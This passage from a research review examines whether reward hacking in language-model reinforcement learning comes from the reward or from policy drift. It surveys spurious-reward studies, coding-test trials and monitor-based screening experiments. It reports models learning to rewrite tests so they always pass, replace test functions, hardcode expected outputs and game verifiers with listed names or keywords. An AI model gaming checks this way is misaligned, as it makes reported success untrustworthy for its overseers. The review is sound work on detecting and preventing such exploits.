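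Qwen's gains from random rewards did not carry over to other model families. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Meta's Llama models and OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, improved little or got worse. Qwen's gains also mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a more recent mathematics competition.

A low starting score may explain part of the gain. Chandak and colleagues argue that a model claimed to reason better after training should at least outperform the original model prompted with a few worked examples. Qwen2.5-Math is very sensitive to the wording of its prompt, and the *Spurious Rewards* experiments left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box. Some of the 21.4-point gain could therefore come from presenting answers better.

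### How clipping could favour likely responses

*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gains to clipping, which it argues strengthens whatever the model already tends to write, such as Qwen's reasoning in the style of computer code.

The mechanism works only with more than one update per batch. Under random rewards, upward and downward pushes on a token's probability normally cancel. But once the probability has moved past the clipping limit, usually 20% from its value at the start of the batch, clipping removes the pushes that would move it further and leaves only those that move it back.

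For very likely tokens, this correction from clipping can push the probability up on average but never down. A token that started at 0.9 would have to reach 1.08 to cross the upper limit, which is impossible, but it can fall below its lower limit of 0.72. A token that started at 0.1 can cross both limits, at 0.12 and 0.08. With this clipping range, only tokens that started above 0.83 avoid the downward correction.

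If a single token decided between an exploit and an honest program, clipping would favour whichever option already had a probability above 0.83. An exploit chosen 90% of the time could become more common, but one chosen 10% of the time would probably become rarer as the honest program became more likely. Clipping is therefore a poor explanation for the rise of a rare exploit.

### Evidence against the clipping explanation

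In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained the same Qwen model with random rewards, in several runs each with and without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Accuracy often improved without clipping and declined in some runs with it. Mao and colleagues note that the *Spurious Rewards* paper also includes occasional high-scoring runs without clipping, so clipping may not be necessary for the gains, though it may affect how reliably they occur.

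Chen and colleagues also calculated that, with their training settings, the unclipped part of the objective had an expected magnitude at least 17 times that of the correction due to clipping. This calculation is less decisive than their experiments, because the unclipped part averages to zero under random rewards. Its effects partly cancel over many steps, whereas those of a consistent correction would add up. At a ratio of 17, the total effect of a correction that always pointed the same way could become as large as that of the unclipped part after roughly 300 steps.

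They found that clipping had a clearer effect on entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over different responses. Entropy fell with clipping and rose without it, but accuracy could improve in either case. Clipping also stabilised training. Without it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, previously trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model, improved from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy dropped sharply.

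Chen and colleagues argue that stronger models benefit more from random rewards because fewer of their wrong answers can be rewarded by chance. Suppose $n$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct. With correct rewards, the correct responses' total reward would exceed $n$ times the group's mean reward by $n(G-n)/G$. When a coin toss decides each reward, the shortfall from this excess has a variance of $n(G-n)/(4G)$. For a group of 16, the variance is 1 when half the responses are correct and 0.44 when 14 are. The smaller variance may well explain why accuracy fluctuated less in stronger models, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would rise. The average shortfall is the full $n(G-n)/G$, so correct responses gain nothing on average, however strong the model is.

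### Did the model remember the test answers?

Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems, and that almost any training could make it recall the answers more often. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. On newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced sustained gains.

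*Spurious Rewards Paradox (2026)* looked for this recall inside the network by changing activations and individual neurons. It found evidence that middle layers retrieve memorised answers and later layers adapt to them. However, it selected questions that the model answered wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, and treated these as leaked. The model could also have started answering a question correctly because it reasoned or formatted its answer better, so this selection assumes part of what the study sets out to show.

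Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't be the whole explanation, because the distilled Llama model improved under random rewards, while a smaller Qwen2.5-Math model that may also have seen the test problems gained much less. But they also report signs of contamination in both the Llama model's base and teacher models, so contamination could still explain its improvement. Freshly generated problems are a better way to test whether contamination explains the gains.

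### The same responses and rewards, but different models

Mao and colleagues generated arithmetic word problems from templates, so a model could know the method but was unlikely to have memorised the answers. They trained two versions of OLMo 2. One was from the end of general pre-training, and the other was from shortly after the start of mid-training, a later stage with more mathematics and other selected data.

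Each version wrote responses to the training problems, and then both versions trained on the same stored responses with the same coin-toss rewards. The versions therefore did not differ in which correct or incorrect responses happened to be rewarded. The updates used no clipping and no KL penalty. Each row of the table covers 16 runs of 500 updates.

| Source of responses | Version trained | Initial accuracy | Mean gain (points) | Best final accuracy |
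|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more on average with both sets of responses, so the effect of random rewards depends partly on the model being trained. But the best runs are not typical. In the row with the 80% run, only three of the 16 runs gained more than ten points, and six ended at 5% accuracy or below.

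The statistical evidence is also stronger for larger changes in accuracy than for larger gains. Mao and colleagues planned six comparisons between the two versions, and only one was significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, which used responses from the earlier version, the mid-training version's accuracy changed more, counting both rises and falls.

The results also depend on the scoring method. The main scorer could take a number from text that the model wrote after finishing its answer, such as a new question it had invented. When Mao and colleagues stopped reading at the next question, the earlier version started at 41.5% instead of 2.5%, and random rewards lowered its average to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the responses. Its small gains under the main scorer thus became large losses. The mid-training version still improved, from 14.5% to about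 39% with either source.

### Training on meaningless questions

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens and assigned rewards at random. They used a version of OLMo 2 from later in mid-training, which started at about 20.5% accuracy. Some runs kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, along with the question and answer labels. In other runs, the whole prompt was random tokens. They tested all the models on real mathematics problems.

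| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final accuracy | Best final accuracy | Runs that changed by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions with instruction | 32 | 14.0% | 78.0% | 21 |
| Random tokens with instruction | 32 | 17.5% | 68.5% | 16 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4% | 23.0% | 0 |

One run with the instruction more than tripled its accuracy, although it had trained on neither a real question nor an informative reward. Average accuracy still fell, even with real questions. Among runs with random tokens, four with the instruction gained more than ten points, compared with none without it. That difference was not statistically significant, but the difference in how many runs changed substantially in either direction was statistically significant.

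The instruction probably made the model write mathematical responses, so the random updates changed the parameters that produce them. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the prompts without it also contained no digits or words such as "solve" and "answer".

The best score across runs shows only that a run can reach that accuracy, so the mean is needed to show what the procedure tends to do. Choosing the best run also brings back the information that random rewards removed, because someone has to check which answers are correct to find that run. A developer who trained 32 models on random rewards and kept the one that scored highest on a flawed test suite could likewise end up with a model that exploits the flaws, through selection alone.

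### From accuracy to exploits

These studies make it plausible that random updates could make an exploit much more common in some runs, especially if the model can already produce it and the training prompts elicit similar responses. They don't show that exploits tend to become more common. Mao and colleagues' results also suggest that comparing runs with different random seeds can help distinguish the reward's influence from noise. Starting from the early mid-training version of OLMo 2, all four runs with correct rewards ended between 98.5% and 100% accuracy, while eight runs with random rewards ended between 2.5% and 77.5%. If an exploit becomes dominant under the real reward with every seed, chance alone is an unlikely cause, although a systematic drift could still be responsible.

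Training on random rewards can also destroy what a model has learned. In five runs, Mao and colleagues used correct rewards for the first 50 steps and random ones for the remaining 450. One run reached 90.5% accuracy at step 100 and ended at 3%, and another fell from 78.5% to 1%. The other three kept large gains. A learned exploit might fade in the same way if its reward became random.

A few studies have tracked behaviours other than accuracy. In the experiment with shared responses, the proportion of the mid-training version's answers that contained a marker for the final result fell from 93.5% to about half, averaged over 16 runs. The rewards contained no information about the marker, so this drift did not depend on them. A fall is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which random changes tend to make a nearly universal behaviour less common, but the calculation can't explain the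 size of the fall.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) counted how often Qwen2.5-7B used code when solving logic puzzles. Training with correct rewards reduced the use of code, while random rewards had no clear effect. An informative reward can therefore change a habit that a random reward leaves much the same, at least with these tasks and training settings.

*Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) used a closer control than coin tosses. It trained pairs of copies of the same model. One copy earned rewards that depended on its answers, and its twin received the same sequence of rewards whatever it answered. Over eight pairs, the first copies answered "10" in 4,039 of 4,096 attempts, and their twins did so in 634. The connection between answer and reward clearly mattered here, rather than the amount of reward. Each answer also carried a penalty that the twins still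 controlled, so their training still contained some information about their answers.

None of these behaviours is an exploit. No well-known study appears to track an exploit under random or shuffled rewards, although one may exist. The evidence discussed here therefore lacks the most direct test of whether policy drift can make exploits more probable independently of the reward.

### Why equal numbers of steps are not enough

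A random-reward run that produces no exploits is weak evidence against drift if the policy barely moved. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance in parameter space, so it grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps when the steps point in random directions, but with the square of that number when they point the same way. Gao and colleagues observed roughly quadratic growth with a real reward and no KL penalty. A random-reward run with the same learning rate and number of steps may therefore stay much closer to the base model than a real-reward run.

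The random-reward control can also move further than the policy trained on the real reward. When a model passes its tests 90% of the time, all eight responses in a group pass in 43% of groups, and those groups contribute no update. If rewards are assigned by coin toss, all eight are the same in only one group in 128. Late in training, the real reward may therefore produce few updates while the random one keeps moving the policy. Shuffling the real rewards among the responses to each prompt would keep the expected update at zero and reduce this difference, because a group in which every response passed would still contribute no update.

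Differences in training settings make random-reward studies hard to compare. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent improvement in reasoning, but this may be because their policies moved less. Chen and colleagues note that Oertell's team used a fifth of the learning rate and half the batch size of *Spurious Rewards*, and a different training set. Mao and colleagues' main comparison also changed more than the reward, because only the random-reward runs included an extra term based on a reference model.

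A good control would therefore measure KL divergence from the base model on the prompts where exploitation matters, and compare runs at equal divergence. Distance in parameter space is not a reliable substitute. In the random-token experiment, one set of trained parameters moved slightly further without the mathematics instruction than with it (average norms of 2.30 and 2.10), yet accuracy changed much less without it. Even at equal KL divergence, most of the change in a random-reward run may be in unrelated behaviours, so researchers would need many seeds to find out whether exploitation increases on average.

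## Does an exploit become more common when the reward pays for it?

Exploits often become more common when they are rewarded. In several experiments, models that rarely or never used an exploit at first came to rely on it during training, and the exploit stayed much rarer where researchers removed or reduced the reward for it. In a trial on ordinary coding tests, however, wrong programs made up about the same share of passing programs throughout training. They still became more common, because passing programs did, so the constant share doesn't show that the reward had no effect.

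### Changing only the reward

Researchers can test whether rewarding an exploit makes it more common by training two copies of the same model and changing only the reward, as in the robot experiments described earlier. One copy is rewarded for the exploit and the other isn't. A consistent difference in how often they use the exploit suggests that the reward matters, although the difference may include spillover, and the two policies may not have moved equally far.

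The effect of the reward is the difference between the two arms, rather than the change over time within one arm. If an exploit starts at 10%, stays at 10% where it is rewarded, and falls to 4% where it isn't, the reward has kept it 6 points more common than it would have been, even though its rate in the first arm never rose.

In Zhang's trial on MBPP, the running example, the leaky arm earned reward for passing the original tests, and the hardened arm for passing the extra MBPP+ tests instead. Both arms used GRPO without a KL penalty on the same 250 problems for 400 steps, with five random seeds each. Zhang ran the trial first with Qwen2.5-Coder (1.5 billion parameters), then repeated it with DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) and Llama 3.2 (1 billion).

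Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from each base model and ran the original and extra tests on them. A problem's leakiness is the fraction of programs that fail the extra tests, among those that pass the original ones.

### What Zhang planned in advance and what came later

Zhang preregistered some of the analyses by specifying them in writing before the relevant data existed. The others are exploratory, so they are weaker evidence.

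The main preregistered question was whether training on the leaky tests would make a model worse at new problems. Zhang tested both arms on 292 problems that neither had trained on and scored their solutions with the extra tests. The hardened arm of the first model finished 0.20 percentage points ahead. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its lead was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance.

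The bound is less reassuring when compared with the gains from training. Both arms improved by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP problems and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on the other test set, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of the average gain. The bound also covers only lost accuracy, so it doesn't show whether exploits became more common. A model could write more false positives on its training problems without getting worse at new ones.

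The table gives two more preregistered results and the main exploratory result. In the second row, a problem counts as leaky if the audit before training found any false positives.

| | Qwen2.5-Coder | DeepSeek-Coder | Llama 3.2 | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between a problem's leakiness and its share of false positives in training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
| False positives among rewarded programs, leaky minus other problems (points) | +43.8 | +45.6 | +34.4 | Preregistered |
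| False positives that were genuinely wrong code | 47.57% | 45.37% | 62.78% | Exploratory |

The correlation shows that an audit that takes few resources can predict where mistakes will be rewarded. In the first model, it was still 0.79 after Zhang controlled for problem difficulty. But the correlation compares problems with each other, so it doesn't show whether false positives became more common during training.

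The third row comes from an audit of every rewarded false positive. In the first model, 1,342 of 2,821 (47.6%) were wrong programs, with a 95% interval of 36.4% to 60.5%. Many of the others failed because of defects in the extra tests. On one problem, a bug in the reference solution meant that 48 of the 102 extra tests expected wrong answers. The estimated share of wrong programs started at 68.84% and fell as Zhang found more such cases. So about half of the programs counted as exploits in this trial may not be exploits, and the hardened reward wrongly rejects some good programs.

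### Did training only select existing errors?

Zhang infers that training selected mistakes the base models already made and did not teach new ones. This inference is exploratory, and much of it is based on how the share of false positives among rewarded programs changed during training. In the first model, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. It was also flat in Llama 3.2, and it declined in DeepSeek-Coder.

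However, inheritance also predicts a flat share. The proportion of programs passing the original tests rose in all 15 leaky runs, so direct reinforcement may have made false positives more probable along with correct programs. The evidence therefore counts against the reward having favoured false positives over correct programs, but not against the reward having made false positives more probable.

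On the leakiest problems, where every passing program in the audit was a false positive, the share of false positives among rewarded programs had little room to grow. It was 94.6% in groups with both passes and failures. These mixed groups made up 76.8% of all groups on these problems, so false positives regularly earned positive advantages over failing programs. Determining whether false positives became more common would require their frequency among all responses to these problems.

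Zhang's second piece of evidence comes from the base models. Zhang picked 11 problems with persistent false positives, identified the characteristic wrong output for each, and looked for it among the base models' false positives. On nine of the 11, that output was at least as common there as after training. The count depends on how one combines the three models, and two other methods gave seven and ten.

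This is good evidence that the models made these kinds of mistakes before training. We can learn little from it about how often they made them, because the comparison includes only programs that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. If training had doubled the number of false positives without changing their form, the result would have been the same. On all 11 problems, the characteristic outputs were less common among all base-model samples, including those that failed the original tests, than after training, but that comparison also mixes two different groups of programs.

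The set of problems is not ideal either, because on at least three of the 11, the audit excused nearly all the false positives on the grounds of faulty inputs, a disputed reading of the task or a time limit. The outputs on those problems may be typical of the model but not of exploits.

### The comparison with the hardened arm

If the reward sustained the false positives, they should have become rarer in the hardened arm, where the same programs received no reward. Zhang does not report how often programs in the hardened arm passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The trial therefore does not show whether the reward made false positives more common, sustained them or had no effect.

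Across the three models, correct programs, meaning those that passed both sets of tests, made up 40.8% of training responses in the leaky arm and 40.7% in the hardened arm. Rewarding false positives apparently did not reduce the share of correct programs. If it made false positives more common, the extra ones mostly replaced programs that would have failed.

Zhang also separately analyzed the 47 new problems on which the first base model had produced false positives. The hardened arm finished 1.60 points ahead on these, but there was almost no difference on the other MBPP problems. This is weak evidence that rewarding the mistakes sustained them, because the analysis was exploratory, five problems accounted for 60% of the gap, and the gap went the other way in DeepSeek-Coder.

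### A longer run, but few visits to each problem

Because 400 steps may be too few for an exploit to spread, Zhang preregistered a continuation, with new runs of 800 steps for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.2 and three seeds per arm. The main measure was how often all the passing programs in a group were false positives, and it didn't grow in either model. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a rise over the whole run of about 3.4 points for DeepSeek-Coder and about 8 points for Llama 3.2.

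This measure has the same weakness as the share of false positives, because it can stay flat while both kinds of passing program become more common. Correct programs did become more common in both models. In Llama 3.2, the frequency of false positives among all responses also rose by 0.155 points per 100 steps according to one estimation method, but the interval from another method included zero.

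The runs also involved less training than the number of steps suggests. The reported counts imply that each 400-step run sampled 6,400 responses, or 800 groups of eight, so each of the 250 problems came up about three times. In the longer runs, each came up about six times. A wrong program that passes only on its own problem had few chances to earn reward. With so few samples, the policy may not have moved far, even without a KL penalty.

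### Why a rising probe score is ambiguous

A probe is a simple classifier meant to detect a behaviour from a model's internal activations. In some experiments, probe scores for exploitation rise during training. Zhang argues that such a rise can't show whether training created a tendency or selected one that already existed.

Suppose a probe scores every exploit 1 and every other response 0. If the exploit rate goes from 10% to 20%, the average score doubles because the model writes more exploits, even if its activations on any given exploit haven't changed. One remedy is to run the probe on a fixed set of responses before and after training. Another, which Zhang used, is to sample the base model on the same problems and check whether it already writes the exploit.

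A stable internal representation also doesn't show whether a model cheated before reinforcement learning. Zhang cites work by Wu and Tang in which the directions for certain concepts in a model's activations hardly changed during reinforcement learning. This suggests that the concepts existed beforehand, but a model can represent cheating without ever doing it.

Zhang also used the final DeepSeek-Coder and Llama 3.2 models to check whether training had raised the probability of false positives more than that of correct programs. After matching for length, Zhang found no detectable difference. The smallest difference the test could detect was between 0.001 and 0.0024 nats per token, which would change the relative odds by 10% to 27% over a 100-token program. The result is consistent with inheritance but doesn't rule out a modest departure from it.

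### Exploits that spread when they earn reward

Other experiments found much larger changes. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle in two Python files. The first file contains some numbers and a target, and the model has to add an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. The second file contains the test. The model returns both files, so it can also pass by changing the target or by rewriting the test to always succeed. The true answer is easy to check, so the researchers can count these exploits exactly.

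They trained eight instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using GRPO for five passes over the puzzles. Only two learned to exploit the test. One of them, Qwen2.5-3B, was exploiting it about 60% of the time by the end of training, always by changing the target. The other six models improved at the puzzle instead, although the same exploits would have earned them full reward.

Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI model, before reinforcement learning. They kept every solution that passed the test, and 1.2% of these were exploits. The fine-tuned models still almost never exploited the test when reinforcement learning began. Several learned to exploit it within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B reached an exploit rate of 96.3% in the final evaluation (85.0% when it sampled with more randomness). Llama 3.1 8B stayed near zero.

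With the exploits removed from the fine-tuning data, the same reinforcement learning left Qwen2.5-7B's exploit rate near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly. Rewarding the exploit was therefore not enough to make it more common, because the model also had to try it often enough to receive the reward.

In a further experiment, Khalifa and colleagues started from the same fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and reduced the reward for an exploit from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, while an honest solution still earned 1. The exploit rate fell below 20% in all these runs, and larger reductions lowered it further. This is strong evidence for the role of the reward in this model, because even the smallest reduction lowered the rate, although exploits still earned far more than failed attempts and only less than honest solutions.

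Inheritance alone can hardly explain the rise to 96%. It could produce exploit rates near 100% only on puzzles that the model almost never solved, but the run without exploits in its fine-tuning data shows that the model could solve most of them. Inheritance also doesn't easily explain why Llama 3.2 3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% whether 5%, 10% or 20% of its fine-tuning examples were exploits, though the proportion did affect how soon the exploit spread.

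Cheating also became more common on prompts outside the training. Khalifa and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 3% involved cheating after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning on the puzzles. The cheating took a different form than on the puzzles, such as returning the expected answers for the visible tests. The puzzle training never rewarded those responses, so the increase must be spillover or drift. A language model identified the cheating, and its labels had moderate to good agreement with human labels.

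### The same model with two logic checkers

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison closest to the ideal two-arm test. The task is to find a rule that explains why some trains go east and others go west, such as "trains with a red car go east". One checker accepts any answer that gives the right direction for every train in the problem, so a model can pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. The other checker renames the trains first, so a list of the old names fails but a real rule still works.

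Helff and colleagues trained two copies of the same base model, each with a different checker. They measured how often each model used the shortcut by taking the difference between the rewards that the two checkers would give its answers. This difference appeared midway through training and kept growing in the model whose checker rewarded the shortcut, but stayed near zero throughout in the other.

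Unlike Zhang, they tracked the exploit itself in both arms. The shortcut became more common only where it earned reward, so drift shared by both arms can't explain the increase. But the experiment compared only two copies, and a chance discovery of the shortcut in one could have affected the timing.

Helff and colleagues also tested finished models. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral never used the shortcut, while GPT-5 and Olmo 3 did, and they attribute the difference to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. These models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is much weaker evidence than the training experiment. GPT-5-mini used no shortcuts at its low reasoning setting, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Its parameters were presumably the same at every setting, so shortcut use also depends on how much a model reasons.

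### Random errors and systematic errors

Some researchers have concluded that errors in a reward do little lasting harm. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived this for random errors. Let $p$ be the probability of a wrong answer, and let $J$ be the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. In their simplified model of GRPO,

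$$\frac{dp}{dt}=-\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(p)}\,p^2(1-p)^2$$

where $\eta$ sets the speed of learning and $\sigma(p)$ is the standard deviation of the reward. If $J$ is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and errors in the reward only delay this. If $J$ is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with random errors in the reward, and accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of $J$.

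The conclusion changes when the checker makes the same mistake every time. In the earlier example, the model writes correct programs 30% of the time, an exploit 10% and failing programs 60%. The tests accept one in seven of its wrong programs, so $J$ is 1 − 1/7, or 0.86. If the errors were random, every wrong program would have the same one-in-seven chance of reward, and all of them would disappear. But the exploit passes every time, so under inheritance only the failing programs disappear, and the policy ends at 75% correct and 25% exploit. The tests then accept every wrong program that remains, so $J$ falls to zero and learning stops. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training, but the starting value of $J$ isn't enough to predict this outcome.

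Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters to add and subtract decimal numbers, and added specific errors to an otherwise perfect checker. Random errors at rates of 20% and 50% slowed learning but hardly affected final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers in a particular format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

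When the checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, accuracy plateaued at a lower level. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all the wrong answers the models gave. Better arithmetic may explain part of that increase, since a model that is learning to calculate will also make smaller mistakes.

Egashira and colleagues also tested a checker that accepted any response containing a chosen word, and they changed only the word. Correct answers still earned full reward. When the word was "Certainly", the models mostly kept their correct arithmetic and put the word at the beginning, and accuracy again plateaued. When it was "python", they began to write code and invent its output, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

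This result is compatible with the rule that equally rewarded responses keep their relative odds, because the rule applies to complete responses and a model can also learn a general way of answering. A response with the keyword always earns the reward, while an honest attempt earns it only when the arithmetic is right, so using the keyword earns more on average until the model almost never makes mistakes. If using the keyword also leads the model to calculate badly, the reward can reinforce bad arithmetic even though a correct answer would have earned just as much.

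Egashira and colleagues also found that the checker's initial error rate did not reliably predict the outcome. Accuracy could collapse even when the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. It could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on one side of the right answer, but only plateaued when the checker accepted them on both sides, even though the error rate was higher. A one-sided error probably does more harm because it rewards a model for aiming away from the right answer.

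### Why one trial found no growth

The table compares the exploits in these experiments. The rates are not directly comparable, because each study measured something slightly different.

| | Exploit | Model and training | Change in the exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Wrong program that passes weak tests | 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, 400 steps | 14.5% to 15.2% of rewarded programs |
| Khalifa and colleagues, no fine-tuning | Changing the puzzle's target | 3 billion, five passes | To about 60% of responses |
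| Khalifa and colleagues, after fine-tuning | Rewriting the test | 7 billion, five passes | Near zero to 96% of responses |
| Helff and colleagues | Listing examples instead of a rule | Base model with Olmo 3's training procedure | Appeared midway and kept growing |
| Egashira and colleagues | Answer close to the right one | 1.7 and 7 billion, one pass | To nearly 100% of wrong answers |

Model size doesn't explain the differences well. Egashira and colleagues found large effects at 1.7 billion parameters, only slightly more than Zhang's first model has, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model resisted the exploit in *Countdown-Code*. Size may still matter for exploits that are hard to discover.

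The length of training is a better candidate explanation, if measured in responses rather than steps. Egashira and colleagues sampled 256 responses per step, so their models had produced 12,800 by step 50. Each of Zhang's 400-step runs produced half as many, and an 800-step run produced the same number. Zhang's models may have had too little training for a large change.

The kind of exploit probably matters as well. Rewriting the test or using a keyword reliably works on every prompt. A wrong program that passes three weak tests works on one problem, and a model trying to write a correct program has no general way to produce such errors. This matters because Egashira and colleagues went through their problems only once, so a model could reuse a rewarded exploit only on other problems. *Wrong the Same Way* examines the hypothesis that errors shared across prompts explain the disagreement between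 studies.

Ordinary mistakes and deliberate-looking exploits can also occur in the same training data. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 solutions that had passed their tests and that developers had used to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model. All differed from the reference solution, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong. Some were plain bugs, such as a change that loaded only 400 of 589 components. Another solution made an exception for the exact value that the test checked. Rajan did not study how training on these solutions affects a model. If a trick like that exception works on many problems, Zhang's flat result for ordinary bugs is weak evidence about whether it will spread.

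## Does an exploit still spread when exploiting samples are kept out of training?

In the most direct test, researchers removed every exploiting program from the updates, and exploitation still spread in four of ten runs. But the programs they kept included correct ones that used the same trick, so training could still reward its use.

### What removing a sample does

If an exploit spreads only through direct reinforcement, keeping every exploiting sample out of the update should stop the spread. Screening tries to do this by flagging exploits with a detector and ignoring the flagged responses when calculating advantages and updating the model. If the exploit still spreads, either the detector missed some exploiting samples or something other than their reward made the exploit more probable.

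Developers can also penalise flagged responses, or close the loophole so that the check rejects them. Both methods keep the exploit in the update, usually with a negative advantage. Suppose a group of eight responses contains one correct program, three exploits and four failing programs, and that a pass earns 1 and a failure 0. GRPO then gives these advantages:

| | Correct program | Exploit | Failing program |
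|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | +1.0 | +1.0 | −1.0 |
| Screening | +2.0 | not used | −0.5 |
| Loophole closed | +2.6 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Penalty of 2 for an exploit | +1.9 | −1.1 | +0.4 |

Screening doesn't directly make exploits more or less likely, so it is the cleanest test of direct reinforcement. A penalty adds a new reward signal. If exploits disappear under a penalty, then punishing them was enough to stop them, but they might still have spread if their original reward had simply been removed. A large penalty also changes the advantages of other responses. In the last row, failing programs get a positive advantage only because they aren't exploits. A penalty of 1 would have given the same advantages as closing the loophole.

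Screening and penalties both need outside information about which responses are exploits, for the reason Moya and colleagues give. Experimenters can get this information by building a loophole themselves and running the real tests separately.

### Screening a coding exploit

Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, studied Qwen3-4B, a small Alibaba model, with its reasoning mode turned off. As in most of the *SimHack* runs, a program could replace the function meant to test it, and it earned a reward of 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing. A program counted as an exploit if it replaced that function, passed the replacement and failed the real tests.

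The team had published preliminary results in December 2025, from three runs of 200 steps per condition. Before training, the model exploited or tried to exploit the loophole in 0.09% of responses. Without an intervention, exploits outnumbered correct programs after about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The table gives the exploit rate on test problems after training.

| Training condition | Responses that were exploits |
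|---|---|
| Loophole open, no intervention | 79% |
| No loophole | about 0% |
| Loophole open, perfect labels, penalty | about 0% |
| Loophole open, perfect labels, screening | 0.9% |

In another 14% of responses, the models trained without an intervention wrote a correct program but replaced the test anyway.

The runs without a loophole used the same model and training settings and produced almost no exploits, which limits what drift could have contributed. But their prompts didn't mention the test function, so the model had less reason to try replacing it.

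The penalty's success is unsurprising because it cancelled the reward for passing, so a flagged exploit received 0.5, the same as a failing program with no exploit. With perfect labels, this gives almost the same rewards as closing the loophole. The screening result needs more explanation, because exploits became slightly more common even though none of them contributed to the updates.

The follow-up had ten runs of 400 steps per condition. Exploitation broke out in all ten runs without an intervention and in four of the ten with perfect-label screening. The preliminary runs may have been too few or too short to show how far exploitation could rise.

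### Why perfect labels were not enough

Wong and colleagues traced the failure to their definition of an exploit, which covered only programs that failed the real tests. Programs that replaced the test but were also correct stayed in training and earned full reward. Programs that failed their own replacement tests stayed in too. Screening therefore removed every program labeled an exploit without teaching the model that replacing the test was wrong.

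Screening may even have made replacing the test more rewarding relative to honest attempts. Suppose the model solves 20% of problems, whether or not it replaces the test. With the loophole closed, both kinds of program get an average reward of 0.2 × 3.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.1. Now suppose the loophole is open, every replacement test passes, and screening removes the wrong programs that use one. The remaining programs that replace the test are all correct, so their average reward is 3.5, while the average for honest attempts is still 1.1. The update then favours replacing the test, even though this doesn't help the model solve problems.

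The effect would be weaker in practice, because some attempts to replace the test failed and stayed in training with a low reward. In one run that Wong and colleagues examined, most of the responses left after screening were either these failed attempts or correct programs with a replaced test. A penalty avoids the bias because it keeps the wrong programs in the average.

Whether to call this direct reinforcement depends on what counts as the exploit. Wrong programs that passed never received a positive advantage, so they became more common because of training on other responses. But training did directly reward replacing the test whenever the program was correct.

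Exploitation was also less common on easier problems. Wong and colleagues replaced the standard problems, which the model initially solved 20% of the time, with ones it solved 49% of the time. Without an intervention, exploitation then emerged in six of ten runs instead of all ten, and it began about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on easier problems to 800 steps made little difference, so the easier problems apparently did more than delay the exploit.

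Direct reinforcement predicts such an effect. In a group of 16, a single exploit gets an advantage of about +1.7 alongside three correct programs but only about +0.9 alongside eight, so each update reinforces it less when more programs are correct. But the easier problems could also have taught the model better general habits, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

### What happens when the detector makes mistakes

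An exploit that the detector misses keeps its full reward under screening. A detector that catches 90% of exploits reduces their number in the update tenfold, but the remaining ones still make exploitation more probable. If caught exploits are penalized instead, the effect depends on the average reward over caught and missed exploits. With the penalty from the Qwen3-4B experiments, a caught exploit receives 0.5 and a missed one 3.5, so the average at the same 90% catch rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8.

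If the detector also wrongly flags 10% of honest attempts, an honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.2 + 3*s*, where *s* is the model's success rate. Wong and colleagues estimate this reward at about 1.25, because the model was solving roughly 35% of problems when exploitation began. But exploiting earns more reward than an honest attempt on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. A penalty based on a fairly accurate detector can therefore discourage exploits overall while training still reinforces them on hard problems.

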